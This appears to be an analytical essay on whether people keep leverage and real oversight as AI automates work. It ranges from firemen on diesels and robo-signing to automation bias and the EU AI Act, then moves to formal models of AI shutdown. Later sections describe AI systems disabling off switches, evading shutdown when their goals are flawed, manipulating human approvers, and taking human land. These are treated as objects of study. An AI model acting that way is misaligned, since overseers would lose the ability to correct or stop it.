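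Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits before the 1970s. They found that oil began to hold back transitions to democracy only after governments took control of the industry. This supports the theory, because oil money can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government receives it. In 2019 the economist Traviss Cassidy estimated oil's effects using the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations where oil can form, so that countries' choices about drilling wouldn't skew his results. He found that oil production raised incomes but also increased corruption and held back democracy and the state's ability to collect taxes.

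On balance, the later evidence supports a real effect, which seems to work mainly by helping autocracies survive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one. Citizens are much more likely to keep power they already hold when their government stops needing their money than to win it afterwards.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

A related argument is that governments widened the vote because they needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them. Swedish campaigners in the early twentieth century demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle". In Britain, many men who fought in the First World War couldn't vote when it began. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and to some women, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million.

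The same law shows the limits of the argument. It gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property test, so it left out most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without needing them for a war. Russia's tsars conscripted serfs for up to 25 years and gave them no vote.

The tsars needed soldiers as much as anyone, but they could force peasants to serve. British politicians in 1918 faced millions of armed men who expected something in return for their service, and trade unions with more than six million members. They had also just watched a revolution overthrow the tsar. Britain's need for soldiers and workers probably mattered because they could cause serious trouble if they got nothing.

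Welfare kept growing as armies became smaller and more technical, as Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs*. This suggests that military need was not the main reason for governments' generosity. Democratic habits may last longer than the need that helped create them.

### Could people keep political leverage without work?

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, asks what would happen if AI did nearly all human work. He calls the pessimistic view, which is close to Drago and Laine's, the "thin veneer" because it treats rights and welfare as a cover for an underlying balance of power. On this view, people who live on welfare have little leverage even as customers, because the money they spend comes from taxes on the owners of AI. The owners could stop paying those taxes and lose these customers without being worse off.

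Leicht adds that, on the same view, owning a share of compute wouldn't protect people with no other source of power, because someone could take that share from them.

In what Leicht calls the "deep utopia" view, optimists expect people to keep sharing more as they get richer, and AI to make a good life very cheap. Leicht takes the long rise in redistribution seriously, but he thinks it needs an explanation. He also questions how cheap a good life would become. A medieval peasant's standard of living should cost very little today, but nobody sells it because the goods and services on offer have changed.

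Leicht's own view, the "thick veneer", lies between these. He expects institutions to work fairly well for some time after full automation and then to decay. Most taxpayers today have jobs and can imagine losing them, so welfare feels like shared insurance. A small class of owners might come to see everyone else as freeloaders, and by then those people would have no leverage to restore what they had lost. He cites American foreign aid, which the government cut even though it cost little and reportedly did a lot of good.

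Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, since they no longer work yet receive a large share of public spending in most rich countries. But they also vote in large numbers, most of them paid taxes for decades, and younger voters expect to become pensioners. The foreigners who lost American aid had none of these advantages. The contrast suggests that votes and a sense of shared risk can protect people whose work nobody needs, as long as both last.

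Votes count only if those with power respect the result. A leader who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If machines did their jobs, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse. The jobs that protect democracy may therefore be a small share of all jobs, and keeping people in them may matter more than keeping people in most others.

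Leicht doesn't think AI is currently heading for full automation. He would rather reform institutions faster than slow AI down, but he would slow automation if institutions were at risk of falling behind it.

### What turned need into good treatment

Being needed helped people when they could withhold their work, leave for something better and organise. These powers support one another, and a group can be indispensable without having any of them.

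Withholding work protects people only if they can't easily be forced to do it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coercion is most common in low-skilled work that depends on effort, and rarer in work that needs care or skills specific to one employer. That is mildly encouraging for people who supply judgement to AI systems, because an unwilling evaluator can give careless answers that are hard to detect. People who run physical errands for an AI would be easier to coerce, since physical work still gets done when it is forced.

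People can leave only if they have somewhere to go. English serfs gained because landlords competed for them. In Estonia, landlords cooperated against the serfs, who suffered as a result. Human evaluators could change employers if several AI companies needed them, but not if one company or government controlled every advanced system. Savings, land or a guaranteed income would also help, since people could then refuse bad terms without another offer.

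Organisation matters because a system can need people in general without needing any one of them. Suppose an economy's output would fall to zero if everyone stopped working. If labour is scarce and strongly complements machines, a walkout by one worker in a thousand might still reduce output by only about 0.1 per cent. The threat is serious only if the other workers join in.

Engineers could build an AI that depends on people, but that wouldn't give anyone the right to quit or form a union. Those rights come from law and politics, and people are in the best position to secure them while refusing to work still does some damage.

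## Do rules that require a human keep the human's role real?

Laws and contracts can keep people in a job after the work can be done without them. Schulman's idea of compulsory human approval would be such a rule. Older rules about who must ride on a train or sign a document show how long this protection can last and what can happen to the job in the meantime.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shovelled coal and tended the fire while the engineer drove. A diesel locomotive has no fire, and some early American diesels covered long distances with only an engineer in the cab, as Horowitz explains in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. In 1935 the firemen's union threatened to strike against one railroad and won a place for firemen on its diesel passenger trains. Two years later, most of the country's railroads agreed to carry a fireman on nearly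 every diesel.

The railroads gave up little by signing. Horowitz cites estimates that the agreement would create about 700 jobs and add $445,000 a year to payrolls. In 1937 the railroads owned 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, they later told Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel President Reagan set up to investigate the dispute. By 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and the rule covered tens of thousands of jobs.

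It is hard to tell how much the rule cost by then, because the railroads' figures combined firemen with other staff they considered unnecessary. In 1959 they put the total at $500 million a year, according to Time's *Railroads*, and The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported a later claim of $600 million. For firemen alone, Canadian Pacific estimated that removing them from freight and yard diesels would save $5.7 million in the first year, and $11.6 million a year once all its trains ran on diesel.

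An employer who has to keep a worker can still decide how little the worker does. The union argued that firemen still had useful work because they watched the left side of the track, dealt with mechanical trouble and could take over if the engineer fell ill. A US presidential commission listed similar duties in 1962, according to Kemp's *Railroad Work Rules and New Technology*. But a Canadian royal commission that examined the union's arguments found that another crew member already sat on the left side of freight locomotives. Canadian Pacific had also taken responsibility for most repairs away from its engine crews and gave them no tools, so it could then argue that it didn't need firemen for repairs.

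Canadian firemen struck against Canadian Pacific in May 1958 and gave in after three days. The other railway unions had given them too little support, and the trains had kept running.

American firemen kept their jobs much longer. In 1963, with a national strike looming, Congress imposed arbitration, and the arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary", as Time reported. The ruling allowed the railroads to eliminate 90 per cent of these posts. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (D.C. Circuit, 1967), the railroads cut 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in separation benefits. Firemen with more than ten years' service were still guaranteed work until they retired.

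A few thousand firemen's jobs survived for another two decades, partly because a 1972 agreement made the job a training post for future engineers. In 1985 the union's president still argued that firemen kept watch and made running repairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*, but Emergency Board No. 208 concluded that the fireman's duties had disappeared by 1960. In the summer of 1985, the firemen's committees voted 46 to 43 against a deal that could have ended their jobs, which blocked it for every other group in the union. In October the two sides agreed to phase out the last 6,000 firemen by not replacing those who left, as Ruben (1986) describes in *Labor and management continue to combat mutual problems in 1985*.

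Firemen kept a place on American diesels for 48 years after the 1937 agreement, and for 22 years after arbitrators found nearly all of them unnecessary. The rule protected their incomes very well but did much less to keep a second person usefully involved in running the train. The work was the same in Canada, so the Canadian case suggests that the rule lasted because American firemen could credibly threaten to stop the trains.

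Some states also set minimum train crew sizes by law. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that legislatures should decide whether railroad safety requires such laws. A legislature can therefore keep a human role even if the evidence that it helps is weak. That helps anyone who wants a similar rule for AI, but it doesn't ensure that the role will do any good.

### Dockworkers and automated cranes

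USMX's *Master Contract*, which covers dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, is meant to keep people at the controls. The agreement is between an alliance of port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association, and it runs until September 2030. Fortune (2025) reported that union members approved it with nearly 99 per cent in favour after a three-day strike in 2024, and that top pay will rise from $39 to $63 an hour.

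The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. An employer must agree staffing levels with the union, or accept an arbitrator's decision, before introducing most other new technology. The contract allows remote control of the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but a human operator must control the movement of the cargo. Each of these cranes needs at least one operator when it serves ships and trucks at the same time.

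The ban on full automation would protect few jobs by itself, because a terminal where one person presses a start button is not devoid of human interaction. The staffing rules protect more jobs. A terminal that breaks the technology rules has to pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about what 28 operators would earn at $63 an hour, before overtime and benefits, so a large terminal might save money by breaking the rules and paying. The union can also withhold labour from a terminal that has broken the rules and won't admit it, which is a stronger deterrent than the payment.

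West Coast dockworkers, by contrast, accepted a clause that bars their union from interfering with the use of labour-saving devices, as quoted by the employers' association there (PMA, 2025). At one terminal in Long Beach, California, driverless trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

The East Coast contract also protects dockworkers' incomes without requiring employers to keep a human role. Shipping containers eliminated much of the work of packing and unpacking cargo at the docks, and since 1960 employers have paid a royalty on containers that other workers pack or unpack. Two royalties of $1 a ton now pay for extra wage benefits. This gives dockworkers some of the gains from containers, which is close to Restrepo's idea of sharing the income from compute, though on a much smaller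 scale.

### Signing foreclosure papers without reading them

A signature can remain required even if the signer does almost nothing. In about half of American states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. The lender usually supports its case with a sworn statement from an employee who claims to know the facts of the loan. The statement gives the borrower some protection against the lender's mistakes.

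After the housing market collapsed in the late 2000s, banks needed huge numbers of these statements. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Over 21 eight-hour days, that is about one a minute. Erica Johnson-Seck of the bank IndyMac testified that she signed about 750 a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each, so a week's signing took her at most six and a quarter hours. People called the practice robo-signing.

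Borrowers' lawyers exposed the practice by questioning the signers under oath, and it became a national scandal in 2010. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses. Federal regulators had reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. This helps explain why the practice lasted. Reading each file took time and would rarely have changed the outcome, so the banks noticed little difference when their employees stopped. But borrowers whose files contained a serious error lost a safeguard meant for them.

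### Why people stop checking machines

The foreclosure signers were under pressure to work fast. People also tend to check less than they should when a machine has given an answer or raised no alert. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked volunteers to watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

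Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

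Training in how to use AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with help from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the chatbot's advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73 per cent, while those who saw only correct advice averaged 85 per cent.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding AI helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, but the second result will probably matter more as AI improves,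 because AI will be better than people at more tasks.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. A reviewer overrules a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c,

which is higher than p only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to overrule its wrong answers more than nine times as often as its right ones. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to do so more than 99 times as often. Even if she catches half of the mistakes, she lowers overall accuracy unless she wrongly overrules fewer than about one right answer in 200.

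Average accuracy is not always the right measure of a reviewer's value, though a company could use it to argue for dropping her. If letting a wrong answer through does 100 times as much harm as overruling a right one, the required ratio falls from 99 to about one, so almost any attentive reviewer is worth having. The calculation also assumes that the AI's mistakes are honest. A reviewer whose job is to notice an AI pursuing the wrong goal may be valuable even if she makes routine decisions slightly worse.

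Some combinations of humans and AI work well. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and radiologists still decided whom to call back. In the 2025 results, this approach found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual method, in which two radiologists read every image. It also required 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists, though their judgement remained important.

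People can also lose the skill that makes them useful as a check. A 2025 study followed doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for spotting growths during colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. A small randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gives more direct evidence. In it, 52 programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it.

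### How often people approve what an AI asks

Coding agents offer some of the best evidence on human approval in daily use, because many ask permission before they run a command or change a file. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 per cent of these requests. It introduced a mode in which another AI model replaces the user for most approvals, deciding which actions may go ahead without the user's permission.

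A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests may be harmless. In another set of Anthropic's figures, new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention as long as they do watch. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, only 48 per cent of developers said they always check AI-written code before adding it to a project.

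### Handing over judgement

People can keep the final say and still let an AI form their opinions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. One of those colleagues, Duvenaud, also cowrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They searched for conversations that could give users false beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people asked about relationships or health. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and apparently sent them nearly word for word. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

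Among conversations that users gave feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs up more often than average. An AI company that trains its models to please users in the short term could therefore encourage people to hand over their judgement.

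The study measured the potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. It also covered a consumer chatbot, so it doesn't show how often judges or hospital managers hand decisions to AI. But Sharma and colleagues describe how the same habit could matter at work. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people outright. If the people in these teams mostly pass on the AI's suggestions, the teams' work could drift away from human values even though a human is involved in all of it.

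### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a detailed attempt to require more than a token human. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending, policing and the courts. Their makers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, an overseer must be able to

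- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

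These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 gives overseers the means to disagree with a system, but neither it nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or limits how many cases one person may handle. An organisation could train its staff, give them a stop button and still expect them to clear a case every minute. A regulator might decide that this was not effective oversight, but would first have to look at how the staff worked.

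A 2023 European case shows that courts can treat a decision as automated even when a human nominally makes it. EU data protection law restricts important decisions made by machines alone, and a lender can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee make the final decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

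### Jobs reserved for humans

Bill Gates has proposed a broader rule. In an August 2026 essay, he wrote that, as AI improves, "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do" (The National, 2026). He calls these things Human Reserved. He compares the idea to nature reserves, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* gives childcare and jury service as his examples and 40 per cent of jobs as his upper limit.

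Gates returned to the idea in an interview that autumn, but there is still no finished list of reserved jobs. Sunny K S points out in *‘Humans Only’* that the proposal mixes two reasons for reserving work. Some work may need a human to be done well, as Gates believes of the care his father received when he had Alzheimer's disease. Other jobs might deserve protection because the people in them would struggle to find new ones. Sunny K S also asks who would pay for a human when a machine could provide the same service more cheaply.

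Firemen stayed on diesels for the second reason, to protect the people already in the job. This can justify a rule for a generation of workers, but there is little reason to recruit new people into a job that exists only to protect its current workers. The railroads eventually protected existing workers and stopped hiring new ones, which would fit this purpose better than permanently reserving the job for humans.

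The first reason applies only if the human does the work, and a rule about who holds the job can't ensure that. A juror who asks a chatbot how to vote still fills a seat reserved for a human. Courts already forbid jurors to do their own research, but they often learn of violations only when another juror reports them. Some settings would also allow a person to use AI while remaining in charge, and those settings would have all the problems of approval and automation bias.

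### What makes a required role real

Overseers need enough time to disagree. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so an AI that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need more than 200 reviewers. Few companies would pay for that. It would be more honest to require a careful review of the most serious decisions and a random sample of the rest, with a limit on each reviewer's caseload, than to require a signature on everything.

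Human approvers also need some information that doesn't come from the AI. A doctor who sees the scan before the AI's suggestion can form her own view first, though this takes longer. Quizzing the approver, as Schulman suggests, would test whether she understood the explanation, but not whether the explanation was true.

Authority means that a refusal takes effect even if a manager would rather go ahead. In ordinary work, incentives often favor approval, because refusing causes a delay that the overseer's employer notices at once, while approving a mistake may hurt a stranger months later. Overseers are more likely to refuse if their employer can't dismiss them for it and if someone faces a real penalty for approvals made without a proper check.

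That penalty shouldn't fall only on the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. A company that can pass the blame to its overseer has little reason to give her the time and information to do the job.

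Regulators can test whether a required human check is real without relying on the company's description of it. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and record how many the screeners find. A regulator could likewise insert known errors into the decisions an AI sends for approval. A bank employee signing one document a minute would probably miss most of them, even if the paperwork looked complete.

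## Would an AI have its own reason to keep human oversight and human rights?

Laws that require human approval work only while somebody enforces them. They would need much less enforcement if the AI had its own use for human approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI would have such a use.

### When a veto helps the AI

Their model has a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options.

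1. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch.
2. It can tell her what it plans and wait, so that she can let it go ahead or switch it off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the person always knows whether the action would help her, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. She stops the action only when it would hurt her, and hurting her is against the robot's own goal. If the robot thinks the action might help or hurt her, waiting is strictly better. Waiting helps only because her choice gives the robot information about the action's effect on her. If the off switch triggered at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it in place.

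Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the AI is 90 per cent sure that it is good. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting yields

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

The AI therefore does better by waiting if her error rate is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. As the AI becomes more confident, her veto becomes less valuable and this threshold falls.

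| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

At 99 per cent confidence, a perfect judge adds only 0.2, so a small delay could cancel the benefit. Even if the person catches every bad action, the AI does better without her once she wrongly blocks more than about two in 100 good actions. A director who signs everything blocks no actions, good or bad, so she neither helps nor gets in the way. An AI with this goal would have the least reason to get rid of overseers who never object.

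Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can reliably determine what it should do and the toddler can't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Adults who oversee a much more capable AI could end up in the toddler's position.

Developers could deliberately try to keep an AI unsure of itself. In the team's simulations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified had a stronger reason to wait but did less good, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. A developer competing on performance would have a reason to remove the extra doubt.

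### Learning enough to stop asking

The game leaves out the option of an AI disabling its switch, studying people until it knows what they want, and then deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. In the 90 per cent case, waiting for a person who is wrong 5 per cent of the time is worth 8.45. If the AI could find out the truth by itself, and doing so reduced its payoff by 0.3, it would get 8.7. An AI that expects to know better later also has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

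The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is supposed to pursue human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour. People could tell it which colour they prefer, but if they objected to the paperclips themselves, their objection wouldn't match any goal the AI considers possible.

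Defenders of the approach reply that this AI started with the wrong range of possible goals. If the range includes what people really want, and the AI weighs the evidence properly, it will stop deferring only once it judges their interests better than they do. Shutting it down would then be a mistake by their own standards. This reply is reasonable, though developers would still have the hard job of getting the starting range right. Although it defends human welfare, it gives up human oversight, because people could no longer correct the system and would have to trust that it had understood them.

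The AI's uncertainty might also last longer than the objection assumes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI can learn only so much about people's goals by watching them. Suppose an AI thinks a person is equally likely to have goal A or goal B. Only one action serves A, while that action and one other serve B equally well. If the AI sees her take the shared action, its confidence in A rises only to two-thirds, however rational she is. If the two goals have called for exactly the same actions in every situation so far, the AI has learned nothing about which one she has.

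It would then have a reason to consult her before acting in a new situation where the goals conflict. This argument supports human involvement in unfamiliar decisions more than in routine ones. It isn't a complete argument for oversight, because an AI can consult people without letting anyone stop it.

### When the AI is wrong about its own goal

People want an off switch mainly in case something has gone wrong with the AI, but a fault can remove the AI's reason to respect the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in which an AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a person, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which value the risky action has. There is also a one in ten chance that a programmer made a sign error in the AI's goal that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54.

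The AI learns from an order to stop that the risky action would turn out badly for the person. The faulty AI treats this as a reason to go ahead, so it causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other game produced the best possible result of 2, the average would be −0.6, and the person would be better off without the AI.

Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers build in a rule that the AI always obeys shutdown orders, the average result rises to 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can press the button, the faulty version takes that route. Rewarding the AI heavily for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Rewarding it just enough to make up for what it loses can fail, because even a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts, makes avoiding the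 button worthwhile.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can check thoroughly, rather than on the AI having the right beliefs and goals throughout. Such a module would be a restraint that people impose. The AI's own reason for accepting correction is weaker when its goal is flawed, which is when people most need to correct it.

### A person on the path to the goal

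The robot in the off-switch game has the person's good as its goal. Developers often give AI systems a more measurable goal, and sometimes the AI can reach it only through a human decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for whether an AI can have an instrumental control incentive, which is a reason to influence something as a means to its goal. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The AI can have this incentive only if the arrows lead from its decision to the thing it would influence, and from there to the goal.

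One example is a system that picks posts for a user and gets a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. The system can therefore get more reward by changing those opinions, perhaps with posts that stir up strong emotions, if this makes the clicks easier to predict.

Suppose that a bank's AI recommends loans, the law requires an employee to approve each one, and the AI's target is the number of loans issued. The arrows lead from the recommendation to the employee's approval and on to the loan. The AI could get more approvals by recommending better loans, but also by leaving out risks or sending the doubtful cases when she is busiest. The employee is load-bearing because no loan goes out without her, and this gives the AI a reason to influence her judgement. An AI that needs people's approval has a reason to control them, similar to the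 reason cells came to control the mitochondria they need.

The test shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't measure how strong the incentive is, and that somebody has to know which arrows to draw in the diagram. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes an intention, which concerns why an agent chose what it did, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best possible behaviour would benefit from control. An AI may have the incentive and never discover a way to act on it. But training that rewards approval will tend to strengthen whatever behaviour wins approval, whether or not that behaviour is intentional.

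A well-meaning AI can have this incentive too. Suppose the AI that is 99 per cent confident can't bypass its overseer, who is wrong 5 per cent of the time. It would get about 9.4 by waiting for her honest verdict and 9.7 by talking her into approving everything. It might see this persuasion as helping her avoid mistakes.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system that recommends posts for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Designers could train a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked before any posts had changed the user's opinions, so the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions. A bank could similarly reward its AI according to what independent reviewers would decide if they saw the applicant's file but not the AI's arguments. The AI would then have nothing to gain by misleading the employee, but it also wouldn't need her approval to succeed.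 She would keep her power to refuse loans only because the bank or the law required it.

People can reduce the problem by making some decisions before the AI acts, such as setting a limit on total lending. The AI can't influence a limit that is already fixed, though it may still be able to influence next year's.

### Trade and contracts

AI systems might respect people's rights because they benefit from doing so, whether or not they want people's approval. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. A company owns its AI and has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it if its goals differ from the company's. A capable AI with different goals has good reason to resist, and governments would side with the company, so the AI may come to treat people in general as a threat.

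They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual conflict. For illustration, suppose each side gets 3 from peace, 5 from a surprise attack, 0 from being attacked and 1 from mutual conflict. Attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (5 rather than 3) and against a hostile one (1 rather than 0), so both attack and each gets 1 instead of 3.

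Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI might then sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. If many such deals added 4 to each side's return from peace, peace would be worth 7 and a surprise attack only 5. A side that expected to be attacked would still do better by attacking first, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein think the law can also help by giving both sides the same expectations about how each will act.

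They reject some simpler ideas. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach the wronged side would no longer exist to sue. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little if they already expect to be shut down. A bare right not to be shut down would benefit the AI only at people's expense, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful.

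AI systems now need people to own things and sign contracts for them. The proposed rights would end that need, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes to keep people necessary. People would be giving up one way of being useful to AI systems in the hope that trade would create another.

Salib and Goldstein limit the argument to AI that is strong enough to resist people but not strong enough to be sure of defeating them. They expect the argument to cover a wide range of systems, partly because comparative advantage could keep human work worth buying for a long time. But they concede that a much more powerful AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

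### Ants and sunlight

We don't trade with ants, and people often cite this to dismiss trade with a very powerful AI. Grace (2023) answers that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or spotting leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, more cheaply than a human cleaner. We don't hire them because we can't explain the job or the pay to them, and they may not be able to remember a deal. AI systems can talk to us, so the communication problem wouldn't apply.

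Grace allows that people might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. Even then, she suggests, people could offer to move out of the way, which would save the AI the trouble of killing them. This protection is weak because it lasts only while removing people by force is more trouble than making a deal with them, and people who give up their homes in return for their lives may end up far worse off than before.

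In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky makes a stronger objection. An AI can benefit from trading with people and still gain more by taking the land they occupy. Suppose people use a piece of land to make goods worth 10 to an AI and sell them for 5. The AI gains 5 from the trade, but if it could use the land to make goods worth 1,000, it would gain far more by taking it. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have traded with the people who lived there, but the land was often worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

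He is also answering people who expect a superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because space is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For an AI collecting all of that light, leaving Earth its share would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could afford that, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

The objection assumes that the AI would lose little by taking what it wanted, so it applies less to the moderately powerful systems that Salib and Goldstein have in mind. But those systems would start out on Earth, where people occupy much of the land and use much of the energy that an AI could reach. To spare people at that stage, the AI would have to give up a far larger share of the resources within its reach than it would later.

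By Yudkowsky's figures, an AI would do better to leave us our share of the Sun's light if it valued humanity's survival at more than one two-billionth of what it could get from all of that light. He agrees that the outcome depends entirely on whether the AI wants to leave us that share, and he doesn't expect it to want to by default.

### Living under the AIs' law

Robin Hanson hopes people could live on what they own, under a law they share with AI, even if nobody needs human work. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country that respects their property. For this to work, he says, the robots must use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use among themselves.

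AI systems that traded with one another would need a way to enforce their agreements. If taking people's property made them doubt that their own was safe, they would have a reason to protect everyone's. But this argument makes the law load-bearing rather than people, and a system can depend on a law without depending on everyone it covers. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. AI systems could do the same if each could trust the others to take property only from humans.

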